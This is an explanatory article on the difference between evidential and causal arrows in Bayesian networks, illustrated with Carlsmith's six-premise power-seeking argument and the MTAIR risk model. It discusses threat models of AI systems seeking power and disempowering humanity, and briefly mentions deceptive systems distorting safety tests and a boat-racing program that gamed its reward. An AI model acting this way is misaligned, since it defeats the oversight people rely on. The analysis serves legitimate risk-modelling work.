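# Belief networks of arguments and causal models of AI catastrophe

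## What an arrow in a risk graph can mean

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often set out their reasoning as a graph. Each box holds a claim or an event, such as "developers will build AI systems that make long-term plans" or "one of those systems escapes human control". Arrows join the boxes, and many graphs include probabilities from which a computer can calculate the chance of catastrophe. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a large graph that maps the main hypotheses, uncertainties and disagreements in debates about AI catastrophe. The project's software can take in probability estimates. The project built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the most important disagreements.

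An arrow in such a graph can mean at least two things. It can mean that one claim is evidence for another, so that anyone who comes to believe the first should become more confident in the second. It can also mean that one event helps cause another. The difference matters little if the graph only records its author's beliefs. It matters when someone asks what would happen if a government banned a practice or a company trained its models differently, because two graphs can contain the same probabilities and still imply different answers. For example, an arrow between a storm and a barometer reading can fit the same probabilities in either direction, but a causal arrow from the reading to the storm would wrongly imply that tampering with the barometer changes the chance of a storm.

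### Bayesian networks

The standard way to put probabilities on a graph is a Bayesian network. Its nodes are uncertain variables, which in risk graphs are mostly claims that are either true or false. Its arrows never form a loop: nobody can start at a node, follow the arrows and arrive back at the same place. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. Each node has a probability table, which lists how likely each of its values is for every combination of values that its parents might take. A root node has no arrow pointing to it, so its table gives plain probabilities with no conditions attached. To find the probability of one complete state of affairs, one takes the matching entry from each table and multiplies:

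P(x₁, ..., xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × ... × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the joint probability, which is the probability that all the variables take these particular values together. The product on the right is its factorisation. A graph fits a set of joint probabilities exactly when they factorise this way.

Twenty true-or-false claims have 1,048,576 possible combinations, too many for anyone to give each a sensible probability. If no claim has more than three parents, the twenty tables together need at most 160 numbers. Conditional independence justifies this reduction. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one gives you no information about the other. Leaving an arrow out of the graph means assuming an independence of this sort.

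The probabilities in a risk graph can be credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in propositions, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (Pearl 2009) takes this view of probability throughout. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, coined the term "Bayesian network" in 1985, partly to stress that the numbers going into one are subjective. He is also the leading advocate of causal graphs. Every probability in a graph can be one person's credence, whether the arrows are causal or evidential.

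### The same probabilities with the arrow reversed

Philosophers have long used the barometer to distinguish correlation from causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes the example from Jeffrey (1969), in which a fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and shortly afterwards brings a storm.

Leave the pressure out for the moment. Suppose that a storm has probability 0.3, and that the barometer reads low with probability 0.9 if a storm is coming and 0.2 if not. These three numbers fill the tables of a network with one arrow, from storm to barometer. The probability of a low reading is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Someone who sees a low reading can work back to the storm with Bayes' rule:

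P(storm | low) = P(low | storm) × P(storm) / P(low) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

If the reading is not low, the same rule gives 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05.

These results are all that one needs to draw the arrow the other way. In the reversed network the barometer is the root node, with a probability of 0.41 of reading low, and the storm's table has the entries 0.66 and 0.05. The two networks agree on every joint probability (the table keeps a third decimal where it matters):

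| State of affairs | Storm → barometer | Barometer → storm | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, low reading | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.41 × 0.659 | 0.27 |
| Storm, no low reading | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.59 × 0.051 | 0.03 |
| No storm, low reading | 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.41 × 0.341 | 0.14 |
| No storm, no low reading | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.59 × 0.949 | 0.56 |

The two networks give the same answer to any question about what to believe after learning something, because the answer depends only on the last column. Evidence runs both ways along an arrow. If a storm makes a low reading more likely, a low reading must make a storm more likely. Druzdzel and Simon (1993) point out in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* that Bayes' rule can reverse the arcs of a network but not causality.

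People who build networks therefore have some freedom in choosing an arrow's direction, and they use it differently. *Building large-scale Bayesian networks* (Neil, Fenton and Nielson, 2000) gives the example of a person who puts a hand out of a window to judge the temperature. An arrow from temperature to cold hand follows the causation and requires a prior probability that is easy to think about. An arrow from cold hand to temperature follows the inference the person wants to make, and some people find its conditional probabilities easier to estimate. Both directions are mathematically valid, so a reader cannot tell from the numbers in a finished graph whether an arrow follows causation or inference.

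### Pushing the needle by hand

Now suppose that someone opens the barometer and pushes the needle down to "low". This doesn't affect the weather, so the probability of a storm is still 0.3. But if the arrow from barometer to storm stood for causal influence, forcing a low reading would raise that probability to 0.66.

Conditioning means revising probabilities after learning that something is so, and is usually written P(storm | low). Intervention means setting a variable from outside, whatever would normally have determined it, and Pearl writes the result as P(storm | do(low)). In this example, P(storm | low) is 0.66 and P(storm | do(low)) is 0.3. They differ because a low reading carries information about whatever produced it, and so about the weather, unless someone set it by hand.

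A causal graph is a Bayesian network whose arrows stand for direct causal influence, and it comes with a simple rule for interventions. Take the factorisation, delete the factor for the variable that someone is setting, and leave all the others alone:

P(x₁, ..., xₙ | do(xₖ = v)) = the product of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) over every i except k

The formula applies to states in which xₖ equals v, and every other state gets probability zero. Pearl calls it the truncated factorisation. On the graph, it means cutting every arrow that points into the variable being set. In the network that runs from storm to barometer, pushing the needle to low deletes P(low | storm) and leaves P(storm) = 0.3. In the reversed network, the same push deletes only P(low) = 0.41, and the probability of a storm becomes 0.66.

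The rule rests on modularity, the assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. Calling the arrows in a graph causal means that each table holds whether someone has set the parents or only observed them. The reversed network fails this test because its table gives the storm a probability of 0.66 after a low reading, which is false when someone has set the reading by hand. Grünbaum (2023), in *Causal modelling and validation based on observational data and domain knowledge*, concludes more generally that a network that is not causal may describe the joint probabilities perfectly, but that nothing justifies using the truncated formula on it.

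The network that gave the right answer is not quite right either, because tomorrow's storm does not cause today's barometer reading. Both depend on atmospheric pressure, a common cause, meaning a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated. Suppose the pressure is low with probability 0.4. A storm follows with probability 0.72 if the pressure is low and 0.02 if it is not, and the barometer reads low with probability 0.935 if the pressure is low and 0.06 if it is not. Summing over the two pressure states reproduces all four joint probabilities in the table above. The graph also shows a conditional independence that a graph with only two variables could not show. For someone who knows that the pressure is low, the chance of a storm is 0.72 whatever the barometer reads.

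With the pressure included, one can ask about a second intervention. Imagine a technique that sets off a storm at any pressure. The three graphs then give these answers:

| Graph | P(storm \| do(low reading)) | P(low reading \| do(storm)) |
|---|---|---|
| Storm → barometer | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Barometer → storm | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Storm ← pressure → barometer | 0.3 | 0.41 |

The last row shows the correct causes. Each two-variable graph matches it on one intervention but not the other, so a graph that passes a sensible check on one proposed action can still give the wrong prediction for another.

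### Graphs that no observation can separate

Verma and Pearl proved in 1990, in a theorem that Pearl restates, that two graphs fit exactly the same sets of joint probabilities if and only if they share two features. They must join the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and they must have the same places where arrows meet at a node from two parents that no arrow joins. The graph in which pressure influences both storm and barometer is therefore equivalent to a chain from storm through pressure to barometer, and to the same chain reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses these three graphs, with letters for the variables, as its first example of causal structures that probabilities alone cannot distinguish.

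When two arrows point into the same variable, data can reveal their direction. Suppose that a worn spring can also make the barometer read low, and that springs wear out regardless of the weather. Air pressure and the condition of the spring are then independent, but they become dependent once the reading is known. If the reading is low, learning that the spring is worn makes low pressure less likely, because the spring offers another explanation. Reversing either arrow would remove this pattern, so enough data could establish the direction of both.

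The 2023 essay *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, posted on the forum LessWrong, uses an example with four variables: rain, a sprinkler, a wet sidewalk and a slippery sidewalk. A textbook procedure for building the network gives sensible arrows if it starts with rain, but gives arrows from wetness to rain if it starts with the wet sidewalk. Both networks put the probability of rain at 1/4, and they agree on everything else that anyone could observe. They differ when someone intervenes: if a tarpaulin keeps the sidewalk dry, the chance of rain falls in the second network. A reader commented that one reason to prefer the sensible network, even before anyone intervenes, is that it needs eight numbers rather than nine.

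That argument is reasonable for data with converging arrows, as in the rain and sprinkler example here. It doesn't favour either direction for the storm and the barometer, where each direction needs three numbers. It probably helps little with AI catastrophe, because there is no record of past cases to count. The numbers and independences in a risk graph come largely from judgement, so if one direction needs fewer numbers, that may only reflect what the person drawing the graph assumed at the start.

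### Evidential, causal and definitional arrows

An evidential arrow runs from one claim to another that it supports or undermines. In an AI risk graph, it might run from "the model deceived its testers in a safety evaluation" to "the model has goals that its developers did not intend". A belief graph is a Bayesian network whose arrows mean only that learning that one claim is true changes the credence in another.

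A causal arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly influences, such as from "a rival is about to release a similar model" to "the developer cuts its safety testing short". Drawing this arrow commits you to predicting that the developer would be less likely to cut testing short if an outside event delayed the rival and nothing else changed.

Either kind of arrow can connect the same two claims. Unintended goals may cause a model to deceive its testers, and the deception is evidence of the goals, so a causal arrow would run from the goals to the deception and an evidential arrow from the deception to the goals. Using the same numbers as in the barometer example, suppose the credence that a model has unintended goals is 0.3, and that a model with such goals fails a deception test with probability 0.9, while any other model fails it with probability 0.2. If the model passes, the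 credence should fall to about 0.05. But if the developers got the pass by training the model on the test questions, and this changed only its answers, the credence should stay at 0.3, just as it would if someone had moved the barometer's needle by hand. Such training might also change the model's goals, and working out its effect would then require an account of what the training does.

Definitional arrows hold because of what the terms mean. The glossary of *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* expands APS as "Advanced, Planning, Strategic", a label for a class of AI systems. A graph might have one node for each of these three properties and an arrow from each to a node for "this is an APS system". Anyone who knows whether a system has each property also knows whether it is an APS system. That node's probability table therefore has eight rows, with a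 1 where all three properties are present and a 0 everywhere else.

Neil and colleagues found that such non-causal fragments are among the most common in the networks that engineers build. One of their examples defines a system's safety by how often it fails and how severe the failures are. Another defines velocity as distance divided by time. They write that the directions of these arrows "do not indicate causality", only which attributes are used to define others.

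When an arrow represents a definition, it makes sense to intervene on a part but not on the whole. Preventing a system from planning stops it from being an APS system, but nobody can turn a system into an APS system while leaving it unable to plan. The truncated factorisation would still delete the definition and return a probability for an APS system that cannot plan. Philosophers usually rule such cases out in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the standard assumption that a cause and its effect are distinct, so that neither is a part of the other or follows from it by logic.

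One graph can contain more than one kind of arrow. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives an example using Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has filled a box with money or left it empty, depending on what it expects a player to choose. The paper's first graph has causal arrows from both the choice and the prediction to the payoff. It also has an arrow from the choice to the prediction, which the paper labels non-causal because the predictor has already acted. To make the graph causal, the paper replaces that arrow with a common cause of the choice and the prediction, the player's predisposition, much as air pressure is a common cause of a storm and a barometer's reading.

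### Which uses need causal arrows

Whether an AI risk graph needs causal arrows depends on how it is used. Druzdzel and Simon consider causality crucial for policy, but technically not useful for predicting some variables from evidence about others, as in medical diagnosis. Their policy example is a ban on foods high in cholesterol, proposed because people who eat them have more heart disease. A government that didn't know how eating cholesterol affects its level in the blood, and how that level affects the heart, could predict at best that people would eat less cholesterol.

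Under this division, a belief graph is enough for much of what people want from a risk graph. It can combine many credences into one probability of catastrophe, or revise that probability after a surprising test result. Two people who disagree about the total can compare their tables to see where they differ. A belief graph can also identify warning signs, which can be useful even if they have no effect on the outcome, as a barometer is useful although nobody can change the weather with it. But a belief graph is not enough to estimate what a licensing law or a pause in training would accomplish.

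Druzdzel and Simon describe a workaround that they say is common among decision analysts. The analyst adds each possible action to the model as a variable and relies on the decision maker to supply sensible probabilities for what follows. In the reversed barometer model, the analyst would add a node for "someone has pushed the needle" and an arrow from it to the storm. The storm's table would then give a probability of 0.66 when the reading is low and nobody has touched the needle, and 0.3 when someone has forced it low. The model now gives the right answers, and no arrow needs a causal meaning. But whoever entered the 0.3 had to know already that pushing the needle does not affect the weather. That causal knowledge is now in the table instead of the arrows, and it covers only the actions that someone thought to include.

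Each arrow in a causal graph requires an assumption about a mechanism. With those assumptions, the graph can be used to predict the effects of actions that its author never considered. Whether anyone can justify them for AI catastrophe is open to dispute. Druzdzel and Simon state conditions under which a network can be read causally. Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about observed probabilities, applies only to a graph that is already causal. In practice, problems arise when a graph built for one purpose is used for another. For example, an author multiplies a series of conditional credences to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which doesn't require causal arrows. Readers then use the same series to decide which step would be easiest to prevent, which does require them.

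## Carlsmith's power-seeking argument, link by link

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated AI risk using a list of six claims with a probability for each. He wrote it as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He is concerned that people will build AI systems for which power over humans is a useful means to an end, and then lose control of them. The list is easy to turn into a graph, and the links between its claims are of several kinds.

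The claims concern APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. A system is advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It plans if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if this model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

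### The six premises and their probabilities

All of the claims are about what will be true by 2070. The short labels and the running product are additions to Carlsmith's list.

| Label | Claim | Credence, given all earlier claims | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
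| Difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Failure | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
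| Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and asks readers to treat it as tentative. When he used low and high estimates for all six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't include new credences for the individual premises. Even if he were certain of feasibility, the product would be only 7.9%, so his credence in at least one later premise must have risen for the product to pass 10%.

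Later retellings sometimes change both the premises and the figures. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on automatically converting such arguments into Bayesian networks, lists Carlsmith's probabilities as 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65. In its version, the first premise is about transformative AI "this century", not APS systems by 2070. The chapter gives the overall probability as 5%, but the six figures multiply to 6.4%.

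### A chain of conditional credences

Each percentage after the first assumes that all the earlier claims are true. Carlsmith marks this in the list with a vertical bar and the numbers of the premises he is assuming. His 40% for disempowerment is how likely he thinks it is if power-seeking AI systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. Without assuming any of the earlier claims, his credence that disempowerment will happen in the way he describes is 5.4%.

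Multiplying the numbers is legitimate because of a rule that holds for any claims in any order. For three claims it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The order of the list therefore doesn't show what happens first or what causes what. Someone could start with disempowerment and ask about feasibility afterwards. The credence in feasibility would then be 100%, because AI systems that nobody can build can't disempower anyone. The individual numbers would change but their product would not, as when the arrow between the storm and the barometer was reversed. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Carlsmith's argument "maps naturally onto directed acyclic graphs", meaning graphs of arrows without loops. It does, but so does any list of conditional credences, whatever its arrows mean.

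The list works well for tracking how a belief should change. On Carlsmith's numbers, learning that APS systems are feasible raises the probability of all six claims from 5.1% to 7.9%. Also learning that the incentives are strong raises it to 9.9%, and then learning that alignment is difficult raises it to 24.7%. Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) argues more generally that someone who thinks a likely development would bring a small risk can expect to become more worried before becoming less worried. It also describes how he came to put less weight on his gut feeling, which was more sceptical than his explicit reasoning. Such a change can raise a credence without any change in the things that might cause a catastrophe.

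Treated as a Bayesian network, Carlsmith's list of claims is missing most of its probabilities. If each claim can depend on all the earlier ones, the six probability tables need 63 numbers, and Carlsmith gives six. The wording of the claims settles some of the others. If APS systems are not feasible, for example, the probability that deployed APS systems do a trillion dollars of damage is zero. Other entries are open, since developers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, and systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power too. Carlsmith mentions both possibilities, treats the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

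The blanks matter more when someone wants to predict the effect of an action. Suppose a law removed the strong incentives to build APS systems. The probability that all six claims are true would fall to zero, but only because one of them would be false. Developers might still build the systems out of curiosity and cause a catastrophe, and the probability of that depends on the blank entries.

### What kind of arrow each link is

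**Feasibility to incentives.** Carlsmith expects strong incentives mainly because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many tasks, such as running a company or a series of experiments. He also counts cases in which nobody wants these properties for their own sake. If people will pay for tables and the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables. Feasibility has some effect on incentives, since a company can't profit from a system that nobody can build. But incentives probably affect feasibility at least as strongly, because the prospect of profit leads companies to fund the research that makes such systems feasible, so the order of the list is mostly explanatory rather than causal.

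**Incentives to difficulty.** The difficulty premise compares two engineering problems. How they compare is a fact about technology, not an event, and strong demand for APS systems doesn't make them harder to align. Assuming strong incentives may change what one believes about the difficulty, so for this part of the premise the arrow is at most evidential. The premise also requires that misaligned systems look attractive to deploy, which depends on people. Carlsmith expects regulation, legal liability and fear of a backlash to make doubtful systems less attractive, and these influences are causal.

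The difficulty of alignment is a standing fact, but it can still change over time. Carlsmith calls the control of an AI system's objectives a "moving target" because new methods open up new options. The difficulty is a bit like the dryness of a forest, which varies from year to year and can be one of the causes of a fire, but is a condition rather than an event.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces this premise with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals. This is easier to place in a causal graph because it is about what particular systems will be like. It is also a different claim, and the review cautions that its claims are not identical to Carlsmith's. Even if alignment were very hard, everyone might see the problem and hold back from building a misaligned system, while a careless developer might build one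 even if alignment were fairly easy.

**Incentives and difficulty to failure.** These arrows are plausibly causal. In Carlsmith's account, developers find it easier to build systems that are useful and behave well in tests than systems that keep behaving well afterward. Profit, prestige, military advantage or fear of a rival then leads some developers to deploy. If the rewards for deploying were smaller, fewer would presumably take the risk. After deployment, a system meets situations that its tests didn't cover, and in some of them it seeks power. The step from difficulty to failure thus covers building, testing, deployment, exposure to new situations and a great deal of damage. The arrow from feasibility to failure is partly definitional, since an APS system can't be deployed unless somebody was able to build it.

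**Failure to disempowerment.** On Carlsmith's numbers, someone who accepts the first three premises and then learns that AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) should raise their credence in disempowerment from 26% to 40%. The power-seeking would be a cause of the disempowerment, but the damage could also help prevent it. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans, much as nuclear accidents contributed to reductions in the use of nuclear power.

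Visible damage can therefore be both a sign of danger and a cause of greater safety. If a company concealed the damage without changing its systems, disempowerment might become more likely, because nobody would react. The 40% figure can't show this because it applies to worlds in which the damage happens and people respond as they normally would.

**Disempowerment to catastrophe.** Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically have. Whether disempowerment qualifies depends largely on that definition and on what one values, and not on any further event. Some people might think a future run by AI systems would be good, for instance because the systems would be conscious and enjoy their existence, or because all sufficiently intelligent minds would come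 to want similar things. Carlsmith puts the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe at 95%, which leaves a little room for such views.

Part of the remaining uncertainty is factual, because it depends on what the AI systems would do with their power. The probability table for this link therefore includes values between zero and one, unlike the table for the definition of an APS system. But there is no mechanism between disempowerment and catastrophe that a policy could interrupt. A government could try to prevent disempowerment, or to influence the goals of the systems that might cause it. Adopting a narrower definition of catastrophe would lower the estimated probability without changing anything else.

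### The argument drawn as support for a conclusion

In the first drawing, the conclusion is that an existential catastrophe of the kind described happens by 2070. An arrow runs to it from each of the six premises. These arrows are definitional, because the conclusion is true exactly when all six premises are true.

Other arrows are evidential and run to each premise from the reasons for believing it. Expert surveys and extrapolations from machine learning trends support the premise about feasibility. In support of difficulty, Carlsmith cites a program that was supposed to complete a boat race. Its training rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In support of failure, he compares AI with climate change, which has continued to get worse more than thirty years after a scientific consensus began to form. Both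 are examples of problems that could recur. The boat-racing program has no influence on how hard future systems will be to align, and failed climate policy won't make an AI company reckless.

The premises in a diagram like this can be regrouped, and Carlsmith did so in an appendix, partly to guard against the objection that a long list of premises tends to lower the total. The shorter version has three premises: feasibility at 65%, difficulty at 35%, and disempowerment on a catastrophic scale at 20%. The product is 4.6%, which again rounds to 5%. Incentives no longer appear. Their absence doesn't matter to a reader who only wants the total, but they are the most relevant variable for working out what a tax on APS systems would achieve.

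### The argument drawn as a sequence of events

The second drawing starts earlier and has many more boxes. The prospect of profit attracts funding for research, which determines when APS systems become possible. Developers then train particular systems. Each system's objectives depend on how much its developer spends on safety and how good the available methods are by then. Tests shape what the developer believes about those objectives, though a deceptive system may distort the results. The developer's beliefs, the expected rewards and the pressure from rivals determine whether it deploys the system. After that, monitoring, computer security and other AI systems affect whether anyone stops a system that starts to seek power.

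Nearly all of this is in the body of Carlsmith's report, which includes a diagram of the factors behind a decision to deploy. He left it out of the six premises, which is reasonable because he says near the beginning that he is not addressing which interventions could reduce the risk. A causal graph that did address this would have to add at least three variables: the number of actors, the dates of events and the amount of safety effort.

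The premises cover "some" deployed systems but leave out the number of developers. Carlsmith argues that this number matters, because even if most developers are careful, a few may not be. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 5% chance of deploying a system that does enormous damage, and that these chances are independent. With three developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With ten, it is about 40%. Real developers use similar methods and would probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the true difference could be smaller. Still, this drawing shows where an agreement to limit the number of developers would have an effect, which the list of premises does not.

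The list leaves out dates because it covers only whether something happens by 2070. The feasibility premise is true whether APS systems arrive in 2030 or 2069, but the later date allows almost four more decades of safety research. The date of the first serious warning also matters. Carlsmith points out that people will have little time to learn from the first signs of power-seeking if very capable systems follow soon after. A causal graph would need both dates, or at least the interval between them.

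Safety effort would have arrows into several parts of the sequence, since it can improve the methods for aligning systems, the tests before deployment and the monitoring afterwards. It also depends on what rivals do. Carlsmith describes a race in which one developer accepts more risk to stay ahead, its competitors do the same, and the first developer then accepts still more. A Bayesian network can't contain such a loop. The usual remedy is to make a separate copy of each variable for each period, so that one company's safety effort this year influences its rival's effort next year. With ten developers and ten years, safety effort alone would need a hundred boxes.

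## The case for graphs of credences

Carlsmith's six premises follow a single line of argument. Many people who reject his conclusion disagree about claims not on his list, such as whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly. Belief graphs of AI risk began as an attempt to show such disagreements in one diagram.

### From a map of disagreements to a model

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of hypotheses that they considered important and controversial among alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what their overseers intend. One hypothesis is that capabilities will grow explosively on the way to artificial general intelligence, and another is that current machine learning techniques will reach human level without fundamental changes. Arrows show which hypotheses, scenarios and research approaches favour or disfavour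 one another. For instance, correcting AI systems by trial and error assumes that no explosive jump in capabilities will leave too little time for trials.

Cottier and Shah described their arrows as "flows of evidence or soft relations, not absolute logical implications". This let them draw quickly and cover a lot of ground, but it made some arrows hard to interpret later. When a reader asked why an arrow ran from AI systems that behave like agents to humans losing out economically, one of the map's makers replied that, after some months, they were no longer certain of the original reason. Their best guess was a causal claim, that goal-directed behaviour makes the economic competition possible or makes it worse.

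The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to turn this kind of map into a computational model. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) collects eight posts about a preliminary version. David Manheim, whose forum handle is Davidmanheim, led the project with Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander.

The model has two main types of node: variable nodes, which each hold one hypothesis or quantity, and modules, which each contain a smaller graph. Small squares combine claims with AND, OR or NOT. Modules on one side of the top-level diagram cover progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI, a possible race between developers, and analogies with other kinds of intelligence. These lead to modules about when and how people will build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing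 that people do. Further modules cover how fast progress will be around that point and whether safety research will succeed.

The final outputs are failure modes. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, one of the eight posts, describes two groups of them. In one, a misaligned project or coalition gains enough power to neutralise any opposition. In the other, nobody gains that much power, but humanity loses control to many AI systems at once. Misaligned HLMI contributes to both groups. It requires that someone builds HLMI, that nobody has found a way to align it beforehand, and that people can't correct its course afterwards.

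The team planned to calculate the model's results with a Monte Carlo simulation, using expert estimates that users could replace with their own. In each run of such a simulation, a computer randomly draws a value for every root node according to its probabilities, then works along the arrows and records whether a catastrophe occurs. If 1,800 runs out of 10,000 end in catastrophe, the estimate is 18%.

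The team did not think experts were ready to supply the numbers. According to *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, asking when HLMI will arrive is unhelpful if the respondents mean different things by the term or doubt that it makes sense. The team therefore started with card sorting, a method from anthropology. Participants group cards labeled with AI safety terms and explain their groupings, while an interviewer asks whether other people would agree. When the post came out, the team had tried this only internally. The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the chance that the model's structure is wrong, which would reduce confidence in every result.

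In MTAIR's model, an arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the probability estimate for the second. The team writes in the introduction that the model is "not a causal model per se". Some arrows follow causal relationships, but only where that helps to estimate a probability, and those in the top-level diagram show the direction of inference. The model is therefore a belief graph by the team's description.

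### Arrows that mark relevance

This reading of arrows comes from decision analysis, a discipline that helps people make choices under uncertainty, and is older than the debate about AI risk. MTAIR built its model in Analytica, a program that displays models as influence diagrams. Lumina, the company that makes Analytica, credits Ronald Howard and James Matheson with refining and popularising these diagrams in its *Simple influence diagram*. Their paper *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson 2005) dates from the early 1980s, and the journal *Decision Analysis* later reprinted it.

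Howard came to prefer the name "relevance diagram" for a diagram that contains only uncertainties. In his view, an arrow between two uncertain events means that knowing about one is relevant to what you should believe about the other. The word "influence" wrongly suggests that the first event affects how the second turns out.

Relevance is symmetric, so an analyst can reverse an arrow with Bayes' rule, as with the storm and the barometer. Reversing an arrow in a larger graph may require adding others, because each of the two nodes can need the other's parents. Druzdzel and Simon cite Howard and Matheson for the view that such a network records which variables depend on each other and has no inherent connection with causation.

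### What a belief graph calculates

An example with invented numbers shows what such a graph can do. It uses four claims similar to ones in MTAIR's model:

- **Simple brain:** the human brain relies on one simple, general learning algorithm.
- **Easy improvement:** AI systems remain easy to improve once they are near human level.
- **Fast progress:** AI goes from human level to far beyond it very quickly.
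- **Working method:** researchers have a method of aligning HLMI by the time it arrives.

Suppose someone's credence in easy improvement is 50%, and their credence in fast progress is 60% if improvement is easy and 20% if it isn't. Their credence in fast progress must then be 40%. If they had said 70% when asked directly, they would have contradicted themselves, because the answer has to lie between 20% and 60%. People rarely notice such contradictions when they state their credences one at a time. The graph shows that at least one of the numbers has to change, though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

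Suppose also that their credence in a working method is 50%, whatever the speed of progress. They put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if progress is fast and there is no method, 18% if it is slow and there is no method, 10% if it is fast and there is a method, and 2% if it is slow and there is a method. The overall probability is:

(0.4 × 0.5 × 0.50) + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.18) + (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.10) + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.18

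Now a neuroscientist convinces them that the simple-brain claim is true. They had given this claim a 60% chance of being true if improvement is easy and 30% if it is hard. By Bayes' rule, their credence in easy improvement rises from 50% to 67%. This raises their credence in fast progress from 40% to 47% and in catastrophe from 18% to 19.3%. The graph shows how much a discovery about the brain changes their estimate of AI risk, and anyone who finds the change too large or too small can look for the step they disagree with.

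The same calculation shows which uncertainties matter most to the answer:

| Claim | Catastrophe if the claim is true | Catastrophe if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Simple brain | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| Easy improvement | 22% | 14% |
| Fast progress | 30% | 10% |
| Working method | 5.2% | 30.8% |

Two people with these credences could argue about the brain without moving each other's estimate of the risk by more than a few percentage points. Decision analysts measure how much an answer matters to a decision by its "value of clairvoyance", the most someone should pay to learn it before deciding. If a funder would make the same grants whether the risk was 16.9% or 19.3%, learning the truth about the brain is worth nothing for that decision.

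A belief graph can also include disagreements about its own structure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that people dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values of their key parameters. Someone who is unsure which of two accounts of AI progress is right can add a node for that question and give each account a weight.

All this is useful only if people judge small questions better than large ones. A commenter on a more recent set of AI risk models doubted this and guessed that experts would do better if asked directly for the annual risk. Krys, replying for the modellers, wrote that detailed questions had worked better in their experience and that experts in their workshops favoured narrow questions. This gives some support for splitting up the problem, although experts may find a question easier to answer without answering it more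 accurately. Krys also recognised the separate problem of whether the small estimates combine reliably into a final one.

### Analogies and technical possibilities

Belief graphs are especially good at handling arguments by analogy, which are common in debates about AI. One MTAIR module collects evidence from human evolution, cultural history, the brain, machine learning and the wider history of AI, mainly to assess how difficult it will be to improve AI systems that are already at about human level.

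The module treats each analogy like the simple-brain claim above, using a naive Bayes classifier. For each claim, someone estimates how likely it would be if AI were easy to improve and how likely if AI were hard to improve. This separates a claim's truth from its relevance. For example, biologists may be able to establish that intelligence rose rapidly among our hominin ancestors. But if that would be equally likely whether AI is easy or hard to improve, it shouldn't change anyone's mind about AI, however certain the biologists are.

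In the module's diagram, the arrows run from the analogies to the conclusion about AI, but the classifier uses the probabilities of the analogies given the conclusion. This mismatch is harmless in a belief graph because Bayes' rule relates the conditional probabilities in the two directions.

Causation doesn't make sense in either direction. Human evolution didn't make AI easier or harder to improve, and the difficulty of improving AI had no effect on our ancestors. The module also includes evidence from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that if machine learning advanced in leaps, a few papers would have an unusually large share of the citations. But researchers wouldn't make progress any more sudden by agreeing to cite the same five papers.

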